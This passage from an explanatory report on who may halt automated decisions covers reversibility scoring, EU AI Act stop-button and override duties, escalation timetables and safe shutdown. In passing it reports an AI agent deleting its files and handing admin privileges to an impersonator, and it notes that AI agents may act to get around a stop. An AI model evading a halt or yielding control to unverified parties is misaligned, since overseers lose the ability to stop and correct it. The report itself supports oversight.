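| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | People intervene at specific points, and a person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
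| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | As at Level III | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

A draft revision, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the line between Levels II and III. It proposed that people should take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, they would also review its output for accuracy and appropriateness. Departments would have to record complaints, unexpected impacts and overrides, and use them to find problems, which would help with errors that might otherwise go unnoticed. The government adopted amendments on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Existing systems had to comply by 24 June 2026, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada. Human involvement still increases with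 the level, according to the May 2026 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

The line between Level II and Level III matters in this scheme because only Level III decisions have an approval gate. In 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat explained the difference between levels by reversibility and duration. Its current explanation adds the system's context and the risks of its data. A system's actual level depends on its total score across 65 questions, which are worth up to 169 points altogether.

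Level III starts at 51% of the points. The 20 questions about impact, which cover reversibility along with rights, health, income and much else, are worth at most 52 points. A system with the worst possible answer to all 20 and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II. Any real system would score some points elsewhere, but reversibility still carries little weight. The questions about data are worth up to 55 points, so a decision that nobody can undo may rank below an easily corrected one that uses more sensitive information.

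Missing information can also lower the score. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the fewest points, so if nobody has found out whether a decision is reversible, it gets the lowest-risk score on that question.

Departments can also lower their risk score by 15% if they earn at least 80% of the mitigation points, which come from another 41 questions. A system with 95 points (56%) would be at Level III, but the deduction brings it down to about 81 points (48%), which is Level II. Some of the measures that earn mitigation points, such as a good appeals process, make mistakes easier to correct. Others, such as consultation and privacy protection, are worthwhile but don't make a final decision any easier to reverse.

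In the descriptions of the levels, severity, permanence and duration rise together, but that isn't true of every decision. For example, a woman might apply for a visa to attend her father's funeral and be refused by mistake. The refusal looks like Level II because it concerns one short trip and officials can reverse it at any time, but reversing it after the funeral wouldn't help her. The levels also apply to whole systems, so a department that knows its system is at Level II still doesn't know on which day an error in this woman's file becomes final.

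Some of this coarseness is reasonable, because a single rating per system is also a convenient way to set how much outside review the system gets and how much training its users need. A department can still separate its answers about reversibility from the total and use them to start its own table.

The EU AI Act uses reversibility to help decide which uses of AI are high-risk and so need human oversight. Article 7(2), as adopted in 2024, lists the factors that the European Commission must consider before adding a use to the high-risk list. One is how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome with the technical means available. The Act doesn't count an outcome as easily reversible if it harms health, safety or fundamental rights.

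That exclusion errs in the opposite direction from the Canadian scoring. If wrongly stopping a benefit harmed a fundamental right, the stoppage would fall into the same category as the permanent loss of a home, even if an official restored the benefit the same afternoon. This caution makes sense for a regulator deciding which kinds of system need safeguards. But a benefits agency that applied the rule to its own process might mark every step as irreversible, which would not help it work out when somebody has to act.

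### Moving the point of no return

An organisation that can't get a warning in time can sometimes postpone the irreversible step. The wholesaler could hold the first payment to any changed bank account for two working days. For a payment due on Monday, the point of no return would move to 17:00 on Wednesday and the deadline for an alert to 16:10 that day. The delay would give the real supplier time to read its notice and object.

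Honest suppliers who have changed banks must wait two days for their money. Suppose one changed account in 200 belongs to a fraudster, each fraud costs $40,000, and the hold catches them all. Each hold then prevents an average loss of $200, and by the option-value reasoning it is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. If the wholesaler held every payment, and only one in 50,000 was fraudulent, each hold would prevent an average loss of 80 cents, so the wholesaler should hold only the payments to changed accounts.

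Delayed deletion works in a similar way. The software hides a record from ordinary users for a set period before erasing it, and an administrator can restore it until then. Storing the records usually costs little, but a thief can steal them during that period, and a customer who asked for her data to be erased may have a legal right to prompt deletion. The period also has to be longer than it takes people to notice errors. The wholesaler keeps backups for seven days, but a supplier that misses its payment notice may not complain for a month.

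In a staged release, a new version of the software handles a small share of cases before it handles the rest. Perez describes the staged return of two Anthropic models, which the company had withdrawn from all users on 12 June 2026 after a US government order barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic finished restoring access on 1 July, after training a filter to block a known way around the models' safeguards. Users in the later stages had to wait, as is usual with staging. A wholesaler would also have to run two versions of its payment software side by side. Staging limits how many payments a fault can affect, but it doesn't make a misdirected payment any easier to recover.

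A small first batch applies the same idea to a single run. The wholesaler might send 20 of its 2,000 payments, confirm that they arrived correctly, and then send the rest. If a misplaced decimal point has multiplied every payment by ten, the first batch will reveal it. But a small batch can easily miss rare errors. If 1% of payments are wrong, a random batch of 20 has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, chance of containing at least one. Raising that to 95% would take a batch of about 300, and by then the wholesaler would have sent about three wrong payments. The pause also delays the remaining payments, and it is useful only if errors show up during it. Waiting an hour wouldn't expose the fraudster's account, because the bank would report that the money had arrived.

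The wholesaler's cheapest improvement is to change its payment notices, which leaves the point of no return where it is. The software already emails a notice to each supplier's usual address at 17:05, five minutes after the money has gone. If it sent the notice at 09:05 and included the last digits of the receiving account, the real supplier would have seven hours to call the finance manager before 16:10.

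## Who holds the authority to stop, and what the law requires

An alert at 16:10 helps the wholesaler only if its finance manager has the authority to recall the payment file herself. If she needs the finance director's consent and the director is on a plane, the money still leaves at 17:00. The law may require an organisation to have a way to stop its software, or give customers the right to have a person review their case, but it nearly always leaves the organisation to decide which employee can order a stop.

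### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act contains some of the most detailed rules on human oversight. It divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and markets it or puts it into service, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. The oversight duties apply to high-risk uses, such as assessing whether people are creditworthy or qualify for public benefits.

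Article 14 sets out what the provider must enable the people overseeing a system to do. In the text published by the European Commission, paragraph 4(d) requires that they can decline to use the system in any particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. Paragraph 4(e) requires that they can intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

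Both powers apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives a provider some room to argue that its product needs less. The provider can also leave some measures to the deployer instead of building them all in.

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule has no equivalent for loans or benefits, and it doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

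Under Article 26(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. "Natural persons" means human beings, so a lender can't comply by naming its software vendor or a shared mailbox. But it could assign one underwriter or a rota of twelve, because Article 26(3) leaves it free to organise its own staff.

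The Act never defines "authority", and two readings seem possible. An overseer who has to ask permission before pressing the stop button arguably lacks authority in the Act's sense. However, a lender could reply that its underwriters have full authority over single cases, while a director decides about the whole system.

Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend a system when the deployer has "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the supervising authority without undue delay. This obligation falls on the organisation as a whole, so it can be unclear when the duty begins. If a call-centre clerk hears about the lost overtime on Monday and the head of default servicing hears about it on Friday, the Act doesn't specify on which day the lender had reason to consider the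 system a risk.

A financial institution meets its monitoring duty under Article 26(5) if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law. This concession refers only to monitoring, so a bank would probably still have to suspend a system it had reason to think dangerous.

The Act is more precise about the police. Officers who use software to find a suspect in recorded footage generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop that use immediately and delete the personal data linked to it. Legislators could have written a similar rule for lending, though a single rule would have had to suit everything from a village credit union to a multinational bank.

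The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments kept the requirements for an override and a stop button.

### Four questions about any power to stop

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, proposes four questions for judging any arrangement of this kind. They ask what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts in deciding. Applied to the AI Act's general rules for high-risk systems, they produce the following:

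| Question | What the Act provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped? | The system, by a stop button or similar procedure | What counts as a safe state, and how to stop work already sent elsewhere |
| Who may stop it? | Trained people with "authority" oversee it | Which of them may order a halt, and whether they need permission |
| On what evidence? | A "reason to consider" that it presents a risk | How much evidence amounts to a reason |
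| Whose knowledge counts? | Overseers must be competent | Whether a clerk's or a borrower's doubt obliges anyone to act |

Who should have the authority to stop a process depends on who can understand the evidence and whether stopping is itself dangerous. Anyone can see that a man is trapped on an escalator, so it makes sense to let anyone press the stop button. In a chemical plant, few people can read the instruments, and a sudden stop can itself cause an explosion, so the law gives the decision to trained operators. In the borrower's case, a clerk could understand the evidence, a recent payslip, but only a manager who has never spoken to the borrower can stop the sale.

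The AI Act also has no rule on when a suspended system may start again. Aviation law handled this better after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. According to Perez, the American regulator grounded the model in March 2019, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrective work each aircraft needed before flying. If a lender halts its software without a similar list, someone may restart it just because a sales director asked.

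Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation may resume. In the United States, he found no AI-specific instrument that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. These counts depend on which instruments he chose, and they leave out general law, under which a court or a banking regulator can often order a company to stop. But a regulator's order may take months, which is too slow to stop an auction that is days away.

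He also had two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have, in cases of physical harm the missing element was mostly the technical means, while in cases of economic harm, such as fraud and biased risk scores, it was mostly clear authority to use means that already existed. The 80% figure is weak evidence of how often people stop faulty software, because a fault that somebody catches early may never enter a database of harmful incidents. The finding about authority is more useful here, since a mortgage servicer's failures would mostly be economic.

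### Human review before or after the effect

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Unless an exception applies, a human must therefore take part in the decision before it takes effect. The decision can come earlier than a lender expects, because the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that calculating a credit score can itself be the decision.

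The exceptions in Article 22 cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on the contract or on consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their views and contest the decision. They can normally do this only once they know about the decision, and Article 22 doesn't suspend it while they wait for a review. A foreclosure review could therefore comply with the article even if it took place after the auction.

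The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that allow significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in most cases, while keeping tighter limits where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK therefore relies more than before on review after the decision, and a human usually acts only if the person asks.

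California's regulations on automated decision-making technology cover significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. Businesses that already use the technology must comply by 1 January 2027. Most of the duties don't apply if a human is involved before the decision who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. An underwriter who clicks "approve" without opening the file would not meet this test. A business that leaves the decision to software must generally let people opt out beforehand, but it can instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. Under that option, a human might review a refusal only if the applicant appeals.

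Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, is closer to the EU AI Act. It sets a general principle that people keep control of AI systems and can intervene in what they do. Because the principle doesn't specify when, it could apply before or after a decision. The law is more concrete about what follows a serious incident, when developers and providers must fix, suspend or withdraw the system.

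The European, British and Californian rights can lead a reviewer to override a decision, but they don't empower her to halt the system that made it. A reviewer who sees forty successful complaints about overtime in a month may well be the first person to understand the fault, but she can halt the system only if her organisation has given her that power.

### Rules for banks

Financial regulators pay more attention to the organisation's internal arrangements. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a draft of non-binding advice titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The draft defines effective oversight as involving people with "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The word "incentive" doesn't appear in the AI Act's list. Incentive matters because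 an employee may have a working stop button and permission to press it, but know that her bonus depends on not pressing it.

The draft treats a kill switch as one of several forms of oversight, alongside approval of each decision and a customer's right to appeal. The switch can reduce the software's role in stages and hand work back to people instead of shutting everything down, which would suit a lender that can't stop answering applications. For AI agents that carry out financial transactions, the draft suggests human approval or dual authorisation above a set value. It also advises institutions to keep a written record of who is responsible at each stage of a system's life.

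The FSB published its final version on 15 October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it now calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and asks for clear, risk-based conditions under which an agent must seek approval. The FSB also withdrew a suggestion that banks treat agents as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents don't reason like humans. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A bank that chose an overseer for an agent that only drafted payments would therefore have to reconsider that choice once the agent could send them.

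The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, already makes named people responsible for specific areas of a firm. Regulators must approve the people in the most senior jobs, and each has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, regulators can take action against her personally unless she took reasonable steps to prevent the breach or stop it from continuing. This gives a senior manager a strong reason to make sure that someone can stop faulty software, but it doesn't make her the right person to do it. A chief operating officer who answers for every computer system in a bank is unlikely to know about one suspicious payment file, and she may be in a board meeting when it needs to be stopped. She could delegate the power to halt the file to someone closer to it and remain accountable for whether the arrangement works.

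American banking regulators have taken a lighter approach. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other federal agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

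The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving, and leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for them. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The invented servicer's software adds up last year's payslips and compares the total with a limit, so it probably isn't a "model" under the guidance. The program that causes the borrower to lose her house might therefore get less scrutiny than one that forecasts how many borrowers will miss a payment next year.

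For the models it covers, the guidance recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the organisational standing and influence to get changes made. These people examine a model over its lifetime rather than stop a payment at short notice, but an organisation could look for the same qualities when choosing someone for either role.

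### Choosing the person

Before the invented servicer gives its head of default servicing the authority to stop automated decisions, it should check whether she could use that authority when things are going wrong.

She needs to understand the decision more than the technology. To stop the borrower's auction, she has to know that last year's overtime is a poor guide to this year's income and that a sale, unlike a postponement, is final. California's test for a human reviewer is a reasonable starting point because it requires the reviewer to know what the output means, look at other evidence and be able to change the result. The other evidence matters because someone who sees only the software's summary has little basis for disagreeing with it.

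She also needs access to the command that holds a file. If only the IT department can open the screen it is on, whoever is on duty in IT holds the real power. The servicer should give her a working login, the law firm's out-of-hours number and a written instruction to the firm to obey her. The firm must be able to confirm who is calling, because anyone who can impersonate her can misuse her power. Perez cites a case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

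Even a competent person with the right login can run out of time. The wholesaler's finance manager needs 30 minutes to investigate each suspicious payment and must order any recall by 16:40. If four suspicious payments reach her at 15:00, she can investigate three. Recalling the whole file would stop all four, but every other supplier would be paid late. Her employer should tell her in advance that recalling the file is acceptable, because otherwise she may spend the afternoon trying to avoid it.

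Independence is harder to arrange, because the people who know most about a process often gain from keeping it going. Suppose the servicer pays the head of default servicing a bonus for closing files on schedule. Every sale she postpones costs her money, and she bears none of the borrower's loss. Even if she is honest, she may find the software's figures more convincing than she should. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies recognise a similar conflict between the staff who develop a model and those who validate it. The FSB suggests that people who took no part in designing or developing a system should monitor it after launch, and that performance measures should reward the quality of oversight decisions.

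The servicer could instead appoint its head of compliance, who has no bonus tied to foreclosures. But she may work in another building, hear about problems late and hesitate to overrule a department she doesn't understand. Under the guidance on effective challenge, a reviewer needs expertise and standing as well as independence, and few employees have much of all three. One solution is to let either woman stop a sale without the other's consent. The head of default servicing would handle most concerns because she is closest to them, and a clerk who thought she had wrongly refused to stop a sale could go to compliance. The servicer should also remove postponed sales from the bonus calculation, which would cost it very little.

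An employee who stops something profitable may be punished for it. In 1974, two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to go out on a wire-mesh screen high above the floor, less than two weeks after a colleague had fallen through it and died. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and they received written reprimands. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that protects workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to get help another way. The rule covers only danger to the worker, so it would not help a manager who halted a foreclosure to protect a borrower.

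An organisation can fill part of this gap with a written promise not to punish anyone for a halt ordered in good faith. The organisation would have to judge each halt by what the person knew at the time, since some will turn out to have been unnecessary. If the first manager who stops a sale unnecessarily loses her bonus, the next one will hesitate. The promise may still do little for someone who is never promoted again after an expensive halt, because she would struggle to prove the connection.

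Finally, her employer, the servicer, must have the right to stop what other companies do on its behalf, because it doesn't own the software or employ the lawyers. Its contract with the vendor might require a minimum monthly fee whether or not the software runs, or let the vendor restart the system after an update. The investor that owns the loan might charge the servicer for missing a foreclosure deadline. Such terms make a halt more expensive or less reliable, and the manager may learn of them only when she tries to order one.

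The FSB advises institutions to check, before they acquire an AI system, whether its design allows effective oversight and how far the vendor will oversee updates and new versions. The Federal Reserve guidance warns that a vendor may withhold code, data and methods as proprietary. A buyer can manage without the code if it has the right to suspend the service immediately, cancel queued work, keep the records and approve any restart. The buyer can negotiate these terms far more easily before it signs the contract.

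### A name, a rota, a committee or everyone

California's refinery rule, which took effect in October 2017, lets any employee recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge order one. Before then, Perez explains, federal law required plants to assign emergency shutdowns to qualified operators. The employee best placed to notice a danger had only the right to refuse to work in it, which protected that employee but didn't shut down the plant.

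Only one person can give the order partly because stopping a refinery is dangerous. Its pipes hold material under heat and pressure, and operators must shut the unit down in the right sequence. The rule also gives the power to a duty role, whoever is in charge of the unit at the time, so someone awake holds it at three in the morning, when a named manager would be asleep. But everyone on the shift has to know who that person is, so an organisation that uses a duty role should put a name beside every hour of the rota.

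According to Perez, a passenger's power to stop a modern British train depends on where the train is. At a platform, the passenger alarm applies the brakes. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can carry on to a place where passengers can leave safely. Even with this limit, one British rail operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its alarms in 2018.

A committee is the other common choice, and it deserves more credit than it usually gets. Suppose three managers each recognise 70% of the wrongful foreclosures put in front of them and mistakenly object to 5% of the correct ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, different rules produce these results:

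| Who can stop a sale | Wrongful sales stopped | Correct sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One named manager | 70% | 5% |
| Any one of the three | 97% | 14% |
| Two of the three | 78% | 0.7% |
| All three together | 34% | 0.01% |

A majority vote does better than a single manager in both columns. The 78% is the chance that exactly two managers spot the error, 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, plus the chance that all three do, 0.7³. The main argument for naming one person is therefore speed. The committee would have to vote before the auction in at least 89% of the wrongful cases to stop as many as the manager stops alone. Three people in one office might do that, but a risk committee that meets once a month could not. The majority vote's advantage also shrinks if all three managers read the same misleading summary, because they will tend to make the same mistake.

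Letting any one of the three stop a sale catches the most errors, but it delays about one correct sale in seven. That may be acceptable when a delay does little harm, as in the auction example. These estimates apply only if each manager pays as much attention as she would alone. On the Somerville escalator, nobody pressed the button for more than twenty minutes, although anyone could have. If each manager relies on the others and acts on only 30% of wrongful sales, the three together stop about 66%, fewer than one attentive manager would.

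The best arrangement for the servicer probably borrows from both the refinery and the train. Any employee could put a short hold on a sale, because a hold does little damage. The hold would last until the head of default servicing had looked at the file and decided whether to cancel the sale or let it proceed. A committee could decide whether to change the income calculation or replace the software, since those decisions benefit from several opinions and can wait until Thursday.

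This wouldn't suit every process. If any of the wholesaler's clerks could hold the whole payment file, one nervous clerk could leave hundreds of suppliers unpaid on a Friday. The wholesaler might let clerks hold single payments and reserve the whole file for the finance manager. At a benefits agency, halting the software could also stop the payments that people live on, so clerks should be able to stop it from terminating someone's benefits without being able to stop payments.

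### If the named person can't be reached

The usual objection to naming one person is that she becomes a single point of failure. She can be ill, on a flight or out of signal. The usual solution is to name a deputy. Under ideal conditions, where each is unreachable one time in ten for unrelated reasons, both are unreachable only one time in a hundred. A second deputy reduces that to one in a thousand.

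Absences are often related, however. All three may be at the same conference, or the office telephone system may fail. Suppose that some shared problem makes everyone unreachable 2% of the time, and that on all other occasions each person is unreachable one time in ten. The chance that nobody answers is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1ⁿ,

where n is the number of people on the list. That is about 12% with one person, 3% with two and 2.1% with three. The first deputy makes a large difference. The second adds little, because what remains is almost entirely the shared problem. The servicer would gain more from a deputy in another city with a different telephone provider, or from a rule that the law firm postpones the sale if nobody answers.

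A rule for what happens when no one answers reduces the risk of relying on one named person more than a long list of deputies does, because it works even if no one on the list responds. A rule that postpones the decision works only if someone has raised the concern and waiting is safer. For an urgent operation, the rule might have to be that treatment goes ahead if no one answers.

If deputies can act only in the named manager's absence, they also can't step in when she is present and makes the wrong decision out of stubbornness or fear. That is a reason to give the head of compliance her own power to halt decisions, whether or not the manager is available.

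Two people with separate powers may disagree, and one could restart what the other has just stopped. The servicer can prevent this by letting either order a halt but requiring both to agree before the system starts again. A mistaken halt will then last longer, and a manager could obstruct the business by withholding her agreement. The servicer could let the chief executive break a deadlock after two working days, provided the borrower's auction stays off the calendar until then.

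## Triggers, escalation and carrying out a halt

The head of default servicing can't stop a sale unless she knows something is wrong with it, and her order does nothing until it reaches the law firm. The servicer therefore has to decide in advance which signs of trouble should reach her, how quickly, and what her staff must do when she orders a halt.

### Signs of trouble

Some triggers concern a single case. The servicer could hold any file whose next step might lead to someone losing their home. It could hold a file when two sources disagree, such as when last year's payslips show an income more than 10% above the wages now reaching the borrower's bank account. It could also hold the file of a borrower who is seriously ill, recently bereaved or unable to read the servicer's letters.

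A comparison with bank statements would have caught the lost overtime, if the servicer had the statements. Software is less likely to detect that a borrower is vulnerable, because the only sign may be something she tells a clerk by phone. The clerk needs a button that puts the file on hold, since a remark in the notes won't stop a referral.

Other triggers concern the whole system. An underwriter who finds one wrong income will correct it and move on, but several in a week suggest that the calculation is faulty. Suppose staff recheck 50 randomly chosen refusals each week, and 2% of refusals are normally wrong, so they expect about one error. A fault then raises the error rate to 10%. If the alarm goes off at four errors, it will do so by chance about once a year and has a 75% chance of catching the fault in any given week. Requiring five errors cuts false alarms to about one every six years,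 but lowers the weekly chance of catching the fault to 57%. A false alarm takes a few hours to investigate, so the servicer should probably choose four.

Complaints take less work to collect than samples, but they arrive later and only from people who write in. Counting them by cause helps, since ten letters about overtime in one month are clearer evidence of a fault than fifty about unrelated things.

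The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, needs both an upper and a lower limit. If underwriters usually change 4% of refusals and suddenly change 20%, something has gone wrong with the software or its data. If they change none for a month, the software may have become very good, or the underwriters may have stopped reading the cases.

People can also explain an alarm away. Perez writes that when high-pressure alarms went off at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, the operators blamed a familiar problem with condensation in the pipes. The real cause was a toxic liquid, and its release killed four workers. The servicer could require anyone who dismisses an alarm to write down what they checked, which would at least make it harder to dismiss one out of habit.

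### Raising an alarm without proof

A clerk who hears about lost shifts can't prove that the software has the wrong income, and the servicer shouldn't ask her to. In the earlier auction example, postponing a sale was worth the cost whenever the chance of an error was above 2.5%. Even if only one in twenty of the clerk's warnings were right, the postponements would save twice as much as they cost.

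Halting the whole system is far more disruptive than holding one file, so the head of default servicing should want better evidence before she does it. She needs good reason to think the software is doing harm, but she can find out why after the halt.

Victorian railways let almost everyone who worked near the track raise an alarm. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, required drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others to carry detonators, small charges they could fix to the rail for a passing wheel to set off. A driver who heard one had to stop and then go on cautiously, even if he thought the alarm was probably a mistake.

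Anyone who raises an alarm also needs to know that it was received. In 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park. The alarm worked, but the passengers saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them, including some children, climbed out onto the track. A clerk who hears nothing is more likely to stop reporting problems. The servicer should confirm at once that her hold is in place and tell her the outcome later.

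### One path, with times

In this example, a clerk puts a hold on the borrower's file at 09:00 on Friday. The auction is at 10:00 on Tuesday, and the law firm needs to know by noon on Monday whether to postpone it. The office is open from 09:00 to 17:00 on weekdays.

| Who | What she can do | Time to answer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team leader (first reviewer) | Correct the income, or pass the file on with a recommendation | 4 hours | Friday 13:00 |
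| Head of default servicing (stop authority) | Cancel or postpone the sale, release the hold, or halt the software | 2 hours | Friday 15:00 |
| Her deputy | The same, if the head hasn't answered | 2 hours | Friday 17:00 |
| Chief operating officer (senior executive) | The same, if the deputy hasn't answered | 3 hours | Monday 12:00 |
| Nobody has answered | The law firm postpones the sale | | Monday 12:00 |

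Only a decision counts as an answer. If the team leader replies "will look into it", the 13:00 deadline still applies, and the file moves on without her if she hasn't decided by then.

The times add up to eleven working hours, so the full path works only for concerns raised by Friday morning. If the clerk first hears about the lost shifts at 11:00 on Monday, she has an hour and should contact all four people at once. The noon deadline does not change, because it depends on the auction, as in the timing rule for the wholesaler's payment file.

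The senior executive comes last because she probably knows the least about the file. Her main job is to make sure concerns don't go unanswered. She would also learn a good deal about her department from how often she is called.

### When nobody answers

If a manager doesn't respond before an irreversible step, the step should wait, because somebody can still release the file the next day. A manager who has read the file and approves of the sale sends no message unless the rules require one, and a manager who is away sends none either, so silence is very little guide to whether the sale is right. Similarly, under the 1898 railway rules, a driver who heard a detonator and then saw no further signal had to treat the absence of a signal as a sign of danger.

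When waiting causes the harm, holding a request by default is more dangerous than letting it through, so the organisation should provide the help and hold only the refusal or cutoff. If an insurer's software flags a request for insulin as unusual and nobody reviews it, a hold has the same effect as a refusal, and the patient may die within days. If nobody has responded after a few hours, the insurer should release a week's supply and continue the review. A benefits agency that doubts somebody's eligibility should keep paying until a person has decided.

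Some cases have no good default for when nobody responds. Suppose a bank's software flags a transfer as possible fraud, and the transfer is the deposit on a house, due by noon. The customer may lose the house if the bank holds a genuine payment, or her savings if it releases a fraudulent one. The bank therefore has to keep somebody on duty who answers within minutes.

The default can also make managers lazy, because a manager who never answers will never approve a wrongful sale. The servicer should record each hold that no manager answers. If there are many, either the wrong people are on the escalation path or they are getting more alarms than they can read.

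### How many people a gate needs

Suppose a larger lender's software decides 12,000 loan applications a day, and its triggers hold 600 of the decisions until a person approves them. If a proper review takes 8 minutes, the lender needs 80 hours of review a day. An employee with meetings, breaks and training has perhaps 6 hours a day for reviewing, so the lender needs 14 people.

Fourteen reviewers leave the lender little spare capacity. Together they can review 630 cases a day, but if one is ill, the other thirteen can review only 585 of the day's 600 cases, leaving 15 for the next day. If a tenth of the staff are absent on an average day, the lender needs 15 reviewers just to keep up.

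Five people can do 30 hours of review a day, enough for 225 cases, so the other 375 wait. After ten working days, 3,750 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait almost 17 working days. The gate still stops anything from leaving without approval, but by then some applicants will have lost the house or car they wanted to buy.

A manager won't put up with this for long. She may tell the reviewers to clear all 600 cases, which leaves them 3 minutes for each. Or she may release whatever they haven't read by the end of the day, which turns the approval gate into a veto window and lets 375 cases a day through unread. The lender could still describe the arrangement as human approval in its brochure.

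The lender could hire nine more people, or it could hold fewer cases and choose them better. If 192 of the 600 held decisions are wrong, five people who read 225 at random will find about 72 of the wrong ones. If a more selective trigger put 150 of the wrong decisions among the 225 they read, they could find about twice as many in the same time. The lender would have to admit that the other 42 were going out unread, but under random selection about 120 do.

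### When cutting the power is dangerous

Halting a system safely can take more than switching it off. The international machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three ways of stopping a machine. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings it to rest and leaves the power on. A category 0 stop is fine for a fan, but it would make a crane that holds its load with an electromagnet drop the load.

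Perez sorts stops by what surrounds the machine. An escalator needs only a simple stop, because halting it is usually safe, although a sudden jolt can make riders fall. A chemical plant or refinery needs a sequenced stop, which trained staff carry out in a set order. A railway needs a networked stop, because a train standing on the line endangers the one behind it. In 1898, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying detonators on the way. Perez adds a fourth kind for AI agents, which may act to get around the stop.

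On the night of 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, and a running locomotive kept up their pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. The air slowly leaked from the brakes, and shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the middle of the town, where the fire and explosions killed forty-seven people.

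Many chemical plants are designed so that a loss of power or signal moves the process to a safe state. The train's brakes, however, needed power to keep it still. Anyone who plans to rely on an off switch should first find out whether a loss of power or signal would leave the system safe.

Switching off the servicer's server would be a category 0 stop. Borrowers' payments might go unrecorded, staff couldn't open the files they needed to recall, and the law firm would carry on as before. A category 2 stop suits the servicer better, because the software sends nothing more but stays on for people to use. If the wholesaler cuts the power halfway through a payment file, its software may start the file again from the beginning after the restart and pay half the suppliers twice.

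### Carrying out the halt

Suppose the servicer finds six wrong incomes in its weekly sample, and the head of default servicing halts every refusal that relies on last year's overtime. The software has sent 900 such refusals in the past six months. Of these cases, 150 are still within the thirty days before referral, 747 are with the law firm, and three have ended with the home going to a new owner. Twelve of the law firm's cases have an auction in the next two weeks.

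Her staff first block new refusals and referrals, including any that the software has scheduled for the night or will retry after an error. They also have to stop the thirty-day clocks. If the clocks keep running during the halt, the software may refer all 150 borrowers to the lawyers within a minute of restarting.

Next they recall the pending files, starting with the twelve that have auction dates. The law firm confirms each recall in writing, and until it does, the staff assume the auction is still going ahead. If an auction were an hour away, they would call the law firm about it before doing anything else.

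Then they list what the software has already completed. The list includes all 900 borrowers, even those who never complained, because few of them could have known that the software had their income wrong. The servicer can reconsider 897 of the files, but it needs lawyers and probably money to deal with the three homes.

People take over the urgent work while the software is stopped, but they can rarely take over all of it. The larger lender would need 267 reviewers to decide its 12,000 daily applications by hand at 8 minutes each. The lender has to choose beforehand which cases its staff will handle during a halt and what it will tell everyone else.

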